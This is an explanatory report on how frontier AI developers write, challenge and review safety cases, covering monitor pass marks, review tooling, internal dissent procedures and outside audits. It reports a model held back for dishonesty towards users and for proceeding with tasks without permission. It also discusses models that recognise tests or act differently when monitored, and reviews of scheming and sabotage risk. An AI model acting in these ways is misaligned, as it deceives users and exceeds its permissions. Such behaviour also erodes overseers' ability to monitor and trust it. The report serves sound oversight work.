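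One advantage of perplexity over capability tests is that it continues to fall after models have outgrown a benchmark. Developers could therefore be required to write a new safety case when it falls, before anyone discovers what the next model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure, and quotes a METR employee who doubted that it was exactly right for pacing development but preferred it to counting computing power.

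Pachocki acknowledged the weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. A developer that reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable in ways that perplexity does not measure. Infocom also reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculated them on private code.

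Perplexity would determine when a developer has to make a safety case. OpenAI suggested that the first threshold for the case itself should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Its earlier post gave the development of a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as a possible milestone. The post also called for developers to agree on how to red-team safety cases by the time a model is first used. But the proposal leaves enforcement open and, as Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), does not specify where the first limit would be. It also doesn't set a standard that monitoring must meet.

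A pass mark would have to include a detection rate, a level of confidence and a realistic set of misbehaviour to detect. An outside team could plant 300 examples in a model's work. If the monitor caught all of them, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. One miss would raise that limit to about 1 in 63. The team would need 3,000 substantively different examples, again with no misses, to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. It would also have to keep the examples secret and check that the model did not behave differently when it detected signs that an example was planted.

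The standard would also need a maximum rate of false alarms. At a million tasks a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% would give staff 10,000 alarms a day to investigate, and they would soon stop reading carefully. Whoever sets the pass mark would then have to judge how much harm the undetected 1% or 0.1% could do before anyone stopped it. If that harm could be catastrophic, even a perfect score on 3,000 examples would not be enough, and the developer would need further safeguards that do not depend on the monitor.

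## Software and shared resources

Every test result in a safety case, such as a monitor's detection rate, describes one version of one model. Developers may change a model every few weeks, and after each change somebody has to find the claims that relied on the old results, which is slow to do by hand in a large case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It also repeats Tim Kelly's complaint that reviewers need "industrial archaeology" to extract the argument from such documents, and may end up checking little more than the presentation. Software can do much of the searching and record-keeping, but it is less clear whether it can do any of the judging.

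### Argument editors and a common file format

An argument editor is a drawing program that applies the rules of a notation such as GSN. It can warn the writer that a claim has nothing supporting it, or that two claims have the same label. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), existing tools mostly check this kind of structure and offer little help with content and evidence. For example, an editor would not have flagged the claim about the Nimrod's nonexistent fire suppression system as long as the claim had a document attached.

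GSN and CAE diagrams also lack a built-in way to trace a claim to the exact item that supports it. The Object Management Group, a software standards consortium, issued the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) to fill this gap. *ACCESS* (2024) describes how this machine-readable format stores a case in packages for terms, artifacts and arguments. In a cyber case, the terms package would define "novel attack", the artifact package would list the test reports, and the argument package would hold the claims. Because items can cite one another, a program could list every claim that depends on a given test report.

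Each claim also has a status. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) lists six, including "assumed", "defeated" and "axiomatic" (needing no further support). A reviewer with only two days could ask for all the assumed claims and start there.

*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) introduced ACME, an editor that lets engineers use SACM's features while still drawing in GSN. Its developers warned that users remain responsible for writing an accurate case. Progress since then seems slow, because *ACCESS* reported five years later that no tool or approach had yet achieved the complete cases that SACM makes possible. ACME also links claims to the design models that systems engineers use. Frontier developers have evaluation logs, training records and monitoring data instead, and would need new software to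 link claims to them.

A small team can write a good safety case in a word processor. Reviewers who read cases from several companies gain the most from a common format, so they should probably require one rather than wait for developers to adopt it.

### Repeatable tests and version records

AISI released Inspect, its open-source evaluation software, in 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets how the model attempts them (its prompts, tools and number of tries), and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect logs the settings, the model's answers and the scores. A reviewer with the test files and access to the model can run the test again and compare the logs. Models' answers vary between runs, so the reviewer should expect a similar score but not identical text.

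Running a test a second time can expose selective reporting and other simple faults, such as when a developer runs a test of dangerous capabilities five times and reports only the lowest score, but it does not help if the model recognises the test.

Each result also needs a record of what the developer tested. A model's public name is a poor identifier because the developer can release a new version under the same name. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of model weights, is more reliable because it changes if even one weight changes. As well as the fingerprint, the record should include the versions of the system prompt, tools, safeguards and test, since any of these can affect the score. Outside reviewers who can only use the model over the internet can't compute the fingerprint, so they have to trust the developer's figure or ask someone with inside access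 to confirm it.

The links between records can also break. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) covers a hazard-analysis tool built on language models. Its makers ran the tool on itself, and the hazards it listed included links to wrong or missing items and saved data that no longer matched the printed report. Software can check that a link leads somewhere, but a person still has to read the linked report.

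### Handing confidential cases to reviewers

A complete safety case contains trade secrets, and if it covers biological or cyber risks, it may also contain details that would help an attacker. The reviewer can read it on a computer that the developer controls, which limits leaks but lets the developer see what the reviewer looks up and decide which analysis tools are available. A reviewer that takes away an encrypted copy can work more independently but becomes a target for thieves, especially once it holds several companies' cases. Developers and reviewers seem to negotiate these arrangements separately for each engagement. With a standard procedure, they would save time, and smaller reviewers would know what security they have to pay for.

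SACM's packages could help with either arrangement. A developer could show the argument to the whole review team and the board, but restrict the most dangerous test reports to a few people with clearance. A fingerprint of the case would let everyone confirm that they had read the same version.

Reviewers who paste a safety case into a commercial AI chatbot send it to another company, which may compete with the developer. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, ran their models on local machines to keep a manufacturer's documents private. Even a local tool may carry details from one session into the next, a hazard that *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also identifies. A reviewer who used such a tool on two rivals' cases could include one company's secrets in notes on the other and attribute a hazard to the wrong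 model.

### How a dynamic safety case works

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases that developers update as the system changes. Whoever writes the safety case links a claim to an indicator, which the developer measures repeatedly, and sets a limit for it. For example, the expanded cyber template contains the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day. The indicator could be the longest detection delay in recent drills, with a limit of 24 hours. If detection takes 30 hours in a drill, the software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and notifies the reviewer. The developer has then lost part of its argument that the system is safe, although the slow detection doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

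Model updates are trickier because the indicator may not change. Suppose version 1 of a model solves 24 of 200 independent cyber exercises, or 12%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 16%. The developer has promised to keep that bound below 20%. It then trains the model further to improve its office work. Nobody has run the exercises on version 2, so the screen still shows 16%. But the fingerprint on the test result no longer matches the model, so the software marks the result as out of date.

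The developer runs the exercises again and version 2 solves 36 of them, or 18%. That score is under 20%, but the upper bound is now about 23%:

| Claim | Version 1 | Version 2 before retesting | Version 2 after retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solve rate is below 20% | Supported (bound of 16%) | Unsupported (no result) | Unsupported (bound of 23%) |
| Engineers can take the model offline within a day | Supported | Supported, if it runs on the same servers | Supported |
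| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The developer might add more exercises, since a solve rate of 18% on 2,000 of them would lower the bound to about 19.5%. It could also argue from its safeguards instead of from inability. Version 1 should stay in service until the review ends. The case should state this rule in advance, because a team with a finished model and a launch date will be tempted to treat 18% as good enough.

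*Defeater Cards* notes that continuous assurance is limited because people have to choose the triggers beforehand, and that existing frameworks do not cope with changes in context. For example, if an outsider released a free tool that made older models much better at finding security flaws, no fingerprint or indicator would change. The cards partly address this by recording, for each doubt, the system version, the remaining risk and what should prompt another review, but somebody would still have to go through them at fixed intervals. Reviewers should also examine the limits as closely as the results, since a developer that sets its own limits can choose ones that will never be crossed.

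### Language models as writers and reviewers

Researchers have been testing whether language models can write safety cases since at least 2023, when *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* compared 32 cases generated by GPT-4 with two reference cases. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments. Only eight tested whether the idea worked, and six checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman objected that the examples were much smaller than real safety cases and older than the models, which might have seen them in training. They concluded that nobody had shown these tools to be effective.

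Ikhwantri and colleagues came closer to real working conditions. Their AI agent searched a company's own documents and drafted 70 assurance cases for a wildfire-monitoring system, covering seven requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) had a link to a source. It is useful to know before an audit that the other 49 had none. But a link shows only the source the agent gave for the evidence, and Ikhwantri and colleagues say they did not measure whether it was correct.

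They also trained a program to judge whether one statement supports another, and tested it on records from an independent auditor. It was right on 21 of 24 pairs, but because the sample was small, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as two thirds. The product's owner, who was also one of the paper's authors, then rated how well two such programs had highlighted the words that justified their decisions. The owner gave the better program about 3 out of 5 and the weaker one about 2. A language model acting as a judge gave both between 3.2 and 3.4, so its scores did not show the difference the owner had seen.

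Even human experts disagreed when grading defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two reviewers had graded each one from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers gave the same grade on why the flaw mattered for 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%, when chance alone would have given about 57%.

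Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the grading and reported an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84. Their preferred version scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The higher figure seems to include matches with either reviewer, which are easy to achieve when the reviewers disagree and mostly use two grades. The classifier also gave top marks to 86 of the 92 explanations in the test set, whereas each reviewer gave them to 56, so using it as a filter would let most vague objections through.

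Yu and colleagues had four models review four published assurance cases, using three kinds of prompt and four review criteria. They repeated each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher graded them all from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, averaged about 2 with step-by-step instructions and an example, and about 3 without them. All four models sometimes invented problems and overlooked unsupported claims. In the case for a pain-relief pump, two claims had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had any evidence, although one did. The models barely agreed with each other, with kappa values between −0.16 and 0.15. Yu and colleagues had no list of the real errors in the cases, so they could not calculate what share the models missed.

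Studies have measured models' error rates on the related task of hazard analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several of these results. In one study, 64% of a model's responses contained something useful. In another, 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models produced for industrial processes were valid, and in a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. *SAFARI* (2026), a newer benchmark of car hazards, found that models often named the main malfunction but left out a bend or a slippery road. They also misjudged whether the driver could avoid a crash. A fixed rule turns that judgement and two others into the required safety level, so one mistake can give a hazard the wrong level.

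Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments with far stronger ones, so current systems probably have lower error rates. This may help reviewers less than the lower rates suggest, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to notice in an otherwise excellent draft.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag, and act on its incorrect advice. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make them seem more credible (*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that two claims share a label, but has to redo most of the original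 thinking to confirm that a list of hazards is complete. A persuasive explanation may therefore do more harm than good when the reviewer is checking for completeness.

Siddique argues that an AI draft also narrows what people look for. Engineers adopt its categories, spend their time checking the hazards it lists, and doubt any others they think of. He expects these effects to multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards and the AI finds 50%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they find 85%. If the engineer reads the draft first and each of the three effects cuts what he finds by a fifth, he finds only 36% himself and the combined total falls to 68%, slightly less than the 70% he would have found alone.

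The percentages are illustrative, and Siddique's theory has not been tested directly. It does fit a field experiment he cites with 758 consultants, in which those with AI assistance did 19 percentage points worse on work beyond the AI's abilities. It also fits the finding in *Trusting the Tool* that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A sensible routine would be for reviewers to write and save their own list of doubts before asking a model for more.

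Graydon and Lehman observe that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest an alternative that needs fewer resources, giving people a checklist of common defeaters. A trial with planted errors could compare the two approaches. Until someone runs it, developers should use language models mainly for formatting, searching and finding extra objections, and should not count a model's approval as an independent review.

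### Cases and incident records that everyone can use

People learning to write AI safety cases have few complete examples to study. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that its models are incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their developer doesn't share. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, in October 2025 and March 2026. Each of these documents covers only one kind of danger. The makers of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that uses machine learning and is simpler than these models, published it with a complete safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites SMIRK.

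In 2024 AISI planned to become a hub for research on safety case sketches. It intended to publish the sketches where possible, and to extract the publishable parts of sensitive work. AISI is still the obvious organisation to build a library of full cases, since it already works with developers and has handled confidential material. Developers would have to supply the cases, and could agree to release each one a year after retiring the model it covers, with dangerous details removed. A university such as York could maintain the collection if AISI's priorities changed.

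Reviewers would learn more from rejected cases, but these are harder to get. *Defeater Cards* notes that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones, and it comes with a public repository of defeaters for reuse with other systems. A regulator could publish its refusals without names, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess the company. AISI could instead commission flawed cases for imaginary models, with an answer key that explains each error. Experiments like Yu's, which lacked an answer key, could also use these cases. AISI would need to keep some of them secret so that future models could not learn the answers in training.

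Siddique says companies usually keep incident databases closed because of concerns about liability and intellectual property. Writers of safety cases need this information to estimate how often safeguards fail and how long failures go unnoticed. American aviation has a workable model, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others for the aviation regulator, removes identifying details and publishes the results. A government institute with no power to punish could do the same for AI, using reports from developers, their staff and large customers. It would record the model version, the type of safeguard that failed, the time to detection and the safety claim that the incident contradicted. The planned industry standards authority could set the reporting rules, but its founders should not decide which of their own incidents to disclose.

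Comparing two developers' results requires a shared record of test conditions as well as a shared file format. Suppose one developer reports that its model solves 12% of a set of exercises, and another reports 40% for the same set. The second model looks more dangerous, but its developer may have allowed ten attempts per exercise while the first allowed one. If each of the second model's attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would give 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, so the second model would be weaker than the first. A common results sheet would show the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, the human baseline and the confidence bound. The Object Management Group already maintains SACM. AISI could maintain the results sheet and a shared dictionary of terms alongside Inspect, and reviewers could return any case with an incomplete sheet.

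## Writing and challenging a case inside a developer

Before a safety case reaches an outside reviewer, people inside the company have to write it, look for its weaknesses and decide whether it is good enough. This is hard because the people who know a model best have usually spent months building it and want it released.

### Five roles and the Three Lines Model

A developer has five roles to fill. The author team plans and writes the argument. Evidence owners are the staff responsible for particular results, such as whoever runs the cyber exercises. They confirm that the case describes their results correctly and tell the authors when a result goes out of date. The Nimrod case had nobody in this role, although the mechanics had the leak records. An internal challenger looks for reasons to doubt the case. A decision-maker approves the case, refuses it or allows a narrower use than the authors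 asked for. An audit function checks that everyone else followed the procedure and that the procedure works.

In a small company, one person may have to do two of these jobs. An author can reasonably own some of the evidence. But an author who also challenges the case will tend to miss the same problems in both roles, and a decision-maker can't credibly audit their own decisions.

Banks and other large companies often separate such roles with the Three Lines Model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line makes the product and manages its risks from day to day. At a frontier developer, it consists of the training team and most of the evidence owners. The second line consists of risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two. Executives make most decisions, but internal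 audit reports to the board that oversees them, so they can't quietly suppress its findings.

Reviewers further from the work know less about it. An engineer on the training team may remember that a tool was broken during an important test, which an auditor would never learn from the written results. But by objecting, that engineer would delay their own team's model, and they might share the assumption that misled the authors. An auditor has less to lose by objecting, but may be able to check only that the right people signed the form.

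One compromise is to borrow a researcher from a different training team for a few weeks, give them the logs and enough computing power to repeat some of the tests, and have them report to the head of safety. They would understand the methods but have no personal stake in the run. They might still own shares in the company or hope to work for the team they are criticising, so the arrangement improves internal challenge without making it independent.

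### OpenAI's procedure for a training run

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 give the most detailed public description of how a developer might organise this work. The company had halted training of its most capable models because of a security incident when it published them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the steps.

The training team first writes a safety case, which it must complete before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The case must cover how the team trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The Indian Express reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that would block a run. Such limits are useful because the team has to set them before it sees a result it might want to excuse.

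Someone other than the authors then writes a dissenting report. This person looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk, and the training team has to reply.

The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. This is a large change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that leadership can approve or reject. A safety expert who loses the argument under that policy has no formal way to stop a release. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about an earlier version, compared such advisers to the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger but had no power to stop it.

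Three vetoes provide more protection when the leaders think separately. Suppose a case has a serious flaw and each leader has a 50% chance of noticing it. If their judgements are independent, at least one leader will notice it 88% of the time. If all three rely on the same dissenting report, they will mostly notice or miss the flaw together, and the figure falls towards 50%. Three vetoes can also block more sound cases than one would. If each leader independently refused one sound case in ten, together they would block 27% of sound cases.

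Mowshowitz would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that power does not sit at one level of management. That would help with shared blind spots. But a company that has to give its head of safety a veto may appoint someone agreeable. If that person finds no problems, they could do less good than an adviser who does.

The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that this should count in their performance reviews. Whether that works will depend on how OpenAI scores them. If leaders lose a bonus whenever an incident is recorded, they have a reason to keep incidents out of the records. It would be safer to reward leaders for reporting problems early and penalise them for unsupported claims in the safety case.

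Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. This access makes a third line possible, but someone also has to choose which cases to audit, and it should not be the people who approved them.

The last part is a plan for pausing every affected run, which staff must start if they discover something that could invalidate a case, such as a new vulnerability. Developers should keep claims in searchable form so that staff can quickly find the runs that depend on a failed claim. Staff may also have to trace what a misaligned model has already done. According to IT之家, developers should be able to identify every later use of its output, for instance as training data or as grades for another model, so that they can undo the effects if necessary.

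### What was in force by the end of November

In September OpenAI described all this as recommendations that it was putting into practice and expected to revise. Two months later, parts of the procedure were clearly operating, but the evidence for other parts was still mainly the September statement.

| Part of the procedure | September guidelines | Position by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
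| Safety case before a frontier training run | Recommendation, with rollout under way | OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, and every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved one |
| Dissenting report and the team's reply | Recommendation, with rollout under way | No clear public confirmation that the step is routine |
| Veto for each senior leader | Recommendation, with rollout under way | No clear public confirmation that the step is routine |
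| Automatic pause when nobody answers an urgent alert | Recommendation, with rollout under way | A central system can stop research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction |
| Review before internal use and before release | Outside the guidelines, which cover training only | OpenAI says a model needs a safety review to enter each stage |
| Proof of safeguards at capability thresholds shared by all developers | Not included | Proposal to the industry, without a means of enforcement |

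The requirement for an approved case comes from OpenAI's description of Control Room, a system it announced on 9 November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room gives a research job an identification number, which the job sends with every request for model output. Control Room refuses the request if a monitor has ordered the job to stop, and it refuses every request if Control Room itself breaks down. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this last rule already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

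This is a much firmer control than a rule in a handbook, because a researcher without an approved case can't easily run the job. However, a link to a safety case does not show that the case fits the job. A researcher in a hurry could attach a new experiment to an old case written for a weaker model with fewer tools. Control Room would catch the mismatch only if somebody had recorded each case's scope in a form that software can compare with the job, or if auditors sampled jobs every month and read the attached cases.

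The 35 seconds are also a small part of the time it may take to stop a dangerous run. In August, OpenAI was aiming to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that the alert was false if it concerned a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. If both limits still apply and staff use them in full, about an hour passes before Control Room receives an instruction. The figure therefore does not support a claim that "the company can stop a run in 35 seconds".

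In its account of 18 November, OpenAI extended the idea of review from training to a model's whole life cycle, which it divides into research, use by employees, and release to customers. As the model gets more access, the company relies less on containment and more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

The argument in the safety case has to change between stages. During training, its writers can argue that the model could not do much harm even if it tried. Once employees connect the model to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, the writers have to argue at least partly that it will not try, and there is no settled method for that. The most difficult review therefore probably comes when a model leaves the research environment, but OpenAI's most detailed published procedure covers the stage before.

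The November account is also less specific about who decides. OpenAI says only that its advisory group and board committee may be involved, and a reviewer would want to know when their involvement is required.

OpenAI has recently refused to release at least one model. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty towards users and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz notes that Sam Altman described this as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision is encouraging but not much of a test of a release procedure, which must also be able to stop a model that customers would have loved.

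### Dissenting reports and risk cases

The idea of commissioning an opposing argument came from Clymer and colleagues, not OpenAI. They proposed reading a "risk case" beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reject this suggestion on historical grounds. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case itself a "risk case", hoping the new name would change the attitude of the people writing it.

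OpenAI's dissenting report has a separate author who gives their own assessment of the risk, two features taken from the version that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The assessment is important because a challenger who can only list mistakes may leave readers thinking that the case will be fine once the team corrects them. It also helps readers distinguish a challenger who has forty minor corrections from one who thinks the run might cause a disaster.

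It also has something of Haddon-Cave's attitude. According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines label dissents "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain how, so they start from the danger instead of the claim of safety. This is close to the hazard analysis that Feakins and colleagues find missing from AI safety cases, but it comes rather late. If the training team had kept a hazard log since the design stage, the dissenter could start from that and look for what it left out. Without one, the dissenter has to reconstruct months of decisions while an expensive run is on hold.

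The report also falls short of a full risk case because the guidelines assign it to one person, who presumably has other work, while a whole team writes the safety case. One person's effort may be enough to find a single fatal flaw, which is all a countercase needs, but failing to find any flaws does not show that there are none. The dissenter should therefore record how long they had, which files they read and which tests they repeated, so that a leader can judge how much weight to give a mild report.

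Comparing two documents can also shift the burden of proof without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the chief scientist reads both and concludes that there is a 70% chance the run is safe. The safety case easily succeeds if it only has to be more convincing than the dissent, but it should fail if the training team has to show that the run is safe, because a 30% chance of being wrong is too high. Clymer and colleagues' proposal has the same weakness unless the reviewer keeps to the original standard of proof and uses the risk case only to find reasons to doubt the safety case. OpenAI could add this rule to its procedure in one sentence.

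In the sequence 卜 describes, the training team answers the dissent before the case goes to the leaders, so the people who want the run to proceed get the last word. After reading the reply, the dissenter could instead mark each objection as resolved, reduced or still open. Leaders short of time would read the open ones first.

None of this works if employees are afraid to write a harsh report. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers warned in an open letter that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns and said it has never dismissed anyone for that, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders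 do not have the facts to judge between the company and the researchers.

Even if OpenAI's version is accurate, dissenters need written rules on whom they can show sensitive information to. They need such information to do their job, and may want to discuss it with colleagues or take it to the board. Without written rules, they have to guess how the company will later interpret its policy. A guaranteed route to the Safety and Security Committee would help, as would a rule that the manager of the run has no part in the dissenter's next performance review.

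### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Early safety frameworks included little about who would challenge a company's conclusions. METR compared three of them and found only intentions to explore accountability through boards or third parties. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both named internal bodies for the most serious decisions, but asked them to look at different things.

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" about misaligned models, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In it, the company would identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, once a model reached an alert threshold, one or more of three internal councils would review a response plan for approval. A response plan describes what the company will do about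 a danger, which is different from arguing that the remaining risk will be acceptable afterwards, though a council could demand that argument too.

Anthropic built its 2026 policy around risk reports. Its October 2025 report on sabotage is the best guide to what these may look like. That report argued that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not completely negligible. An internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety arguments reviewed the report, and the company published the review. This let outsiders read some of Anthropic's internal disagreement, which is more than OpenAI's September guidelines promise for dissenting reports. OpenAI does promise to publish the findings of investigations into severe incidents, but by then it is too late for a dissenter's warning to prevent the incident.

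Google DeepMind's case that its models are incapable of scheming rests on tests of two abilities a scheming model would need: avoiding oversight and understanding its own situation. It is the clearest structured argument of the group, but also the narrowest.

OpenAI has a second relevant document besides the guidelines. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes a justification of why a model's severe risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would cease to hold. Set against the four components of a safety case, the documents compare as follows:

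| Document | Scope | Objective | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety case for training | A particular run | No published pass mark | Required, with a dissent and a reply | Required, mainly for internal readers |
| OpenAI's justification under its governance framework | A model and its safeguards, with conditions that would end approval | "Acceptable" risk, judged with tiers of capability | Required in writing, with the form left open | Evaluations, red-teaming and expert advice |
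| Anthropic's sabotage report | Particular models, for sabotage only | No acceptable level fixed in advance, though the report states the risk in words | Explicit and public | Public in part |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Scheming only, with no particular release defined | Inability to cause severe harm by scheming | Explicit and public | Public test results |

The objective is the weakest part of developers' published safety-case work. OpenAI's governance framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in its definition of severe harm, but does not set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published arguments that outsiders can criticise step by step, but neither argument covers every severe danger from a model. OpenAI plans to cover a run more completely, but does not appear to have published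 a finished case, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of its first ones.

In its framework, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. An author who follows this rule can't conclude from one low score that a model is unable to do something. Other developers would do well to adopt it.

### What developers have disclosed about the cost

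OpenAI has given the most useful figures, nearly all of them for safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the company's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used for monitored inference (running models to produce output), though the increase varied between kinds of work. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, not to all the company's computing. If monitored inference made up half of a project's computing, for example, the project would need 10% more computing power overall.

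In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it collected evidence from smaller runs. The September incident stopped training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, IT之家 reported, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. A team affected by both pauses would have lost 25 days in about three months. OpenAI also said that securing its research environments involved substantial engineering work and "significant costs and delays", but it did not give a sum.

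These figures do not measure the cost of a safety case, because most of the money and time went on making the systems safer, which OpenAI would have needed to do even without a safety case. HSE's estimate for the offshore industry had the same problem, since it combined the paperwork with repairs to the platforms. The developers have not published comparable figures for the hours staff spend writing a case, challenging it and answering the challenge.

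OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research gives a rough idea of the effort needed to check a safety case. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to examine four claims about whether models might work against the company. An internal team would already know the systems and might need half as long. But a complete case has many more than four claims, and a developer that releases several models a year could not examine each claim that closely. It would have to reuse evidence and concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong.

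Time for careful work already seems short. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches before resigning, wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both statements could be true, because a company can stop after an incident and still give the people who write its safety reports too little time between incidents.

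Part of the pressure comes from competitors, who can keep training while a cautious company waits. RBC-Ukraine, reporting on OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, says shared thresholds are meant to keep careful developers from being put at a commercial disadvantage. Until such thresholds exist, a developer can protect the people who write its safety case only by putting time for dissent and reply into the schedule before the training run begins, and by refusing to shorten that time when the run is late.

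## Review by auditors and regulators

Outside reviewers have no launch date to meet, but they know much less about the model than its developers do and usually have only a few weeks to study it. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk. It published its objections and an account of its dealings with the company, so these reviews are the best public record of what outside review involves.

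METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. The report it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later face under its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and took about four weeks. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took nine weeks and covered a separate argument, that Opus 4.6 could not cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Each review covered one kind of danger, so reviewing a complete safety case would take longer.

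### From the scope to the decision

A full review has six steps, which need different kinds of access and power:

| Step | What the reviewer must see | Power required |
|---|---|---|
| Check the scope | The exact model version, its tools, safeguards and planned users | To refuse a case that does not match the release |
| Test whether the subclaims imply the top claim | The unredacted argument, with the assumptions behind each step | To demand a missing step in writing |
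| Search for defeaters | Internal reviews, incident records and failed experiments | To require unfavourable results |
| Reproduce selected evidence | The model, test files and raw results, with enough computing power | To choose the tests and run them |
| Question the authors | The people who produced or disputed the evidence | To interview staff in private |
| Accept, reject or attach conditions | The whole record, including the developer's replies | To stop a release, and to reopen the case later |

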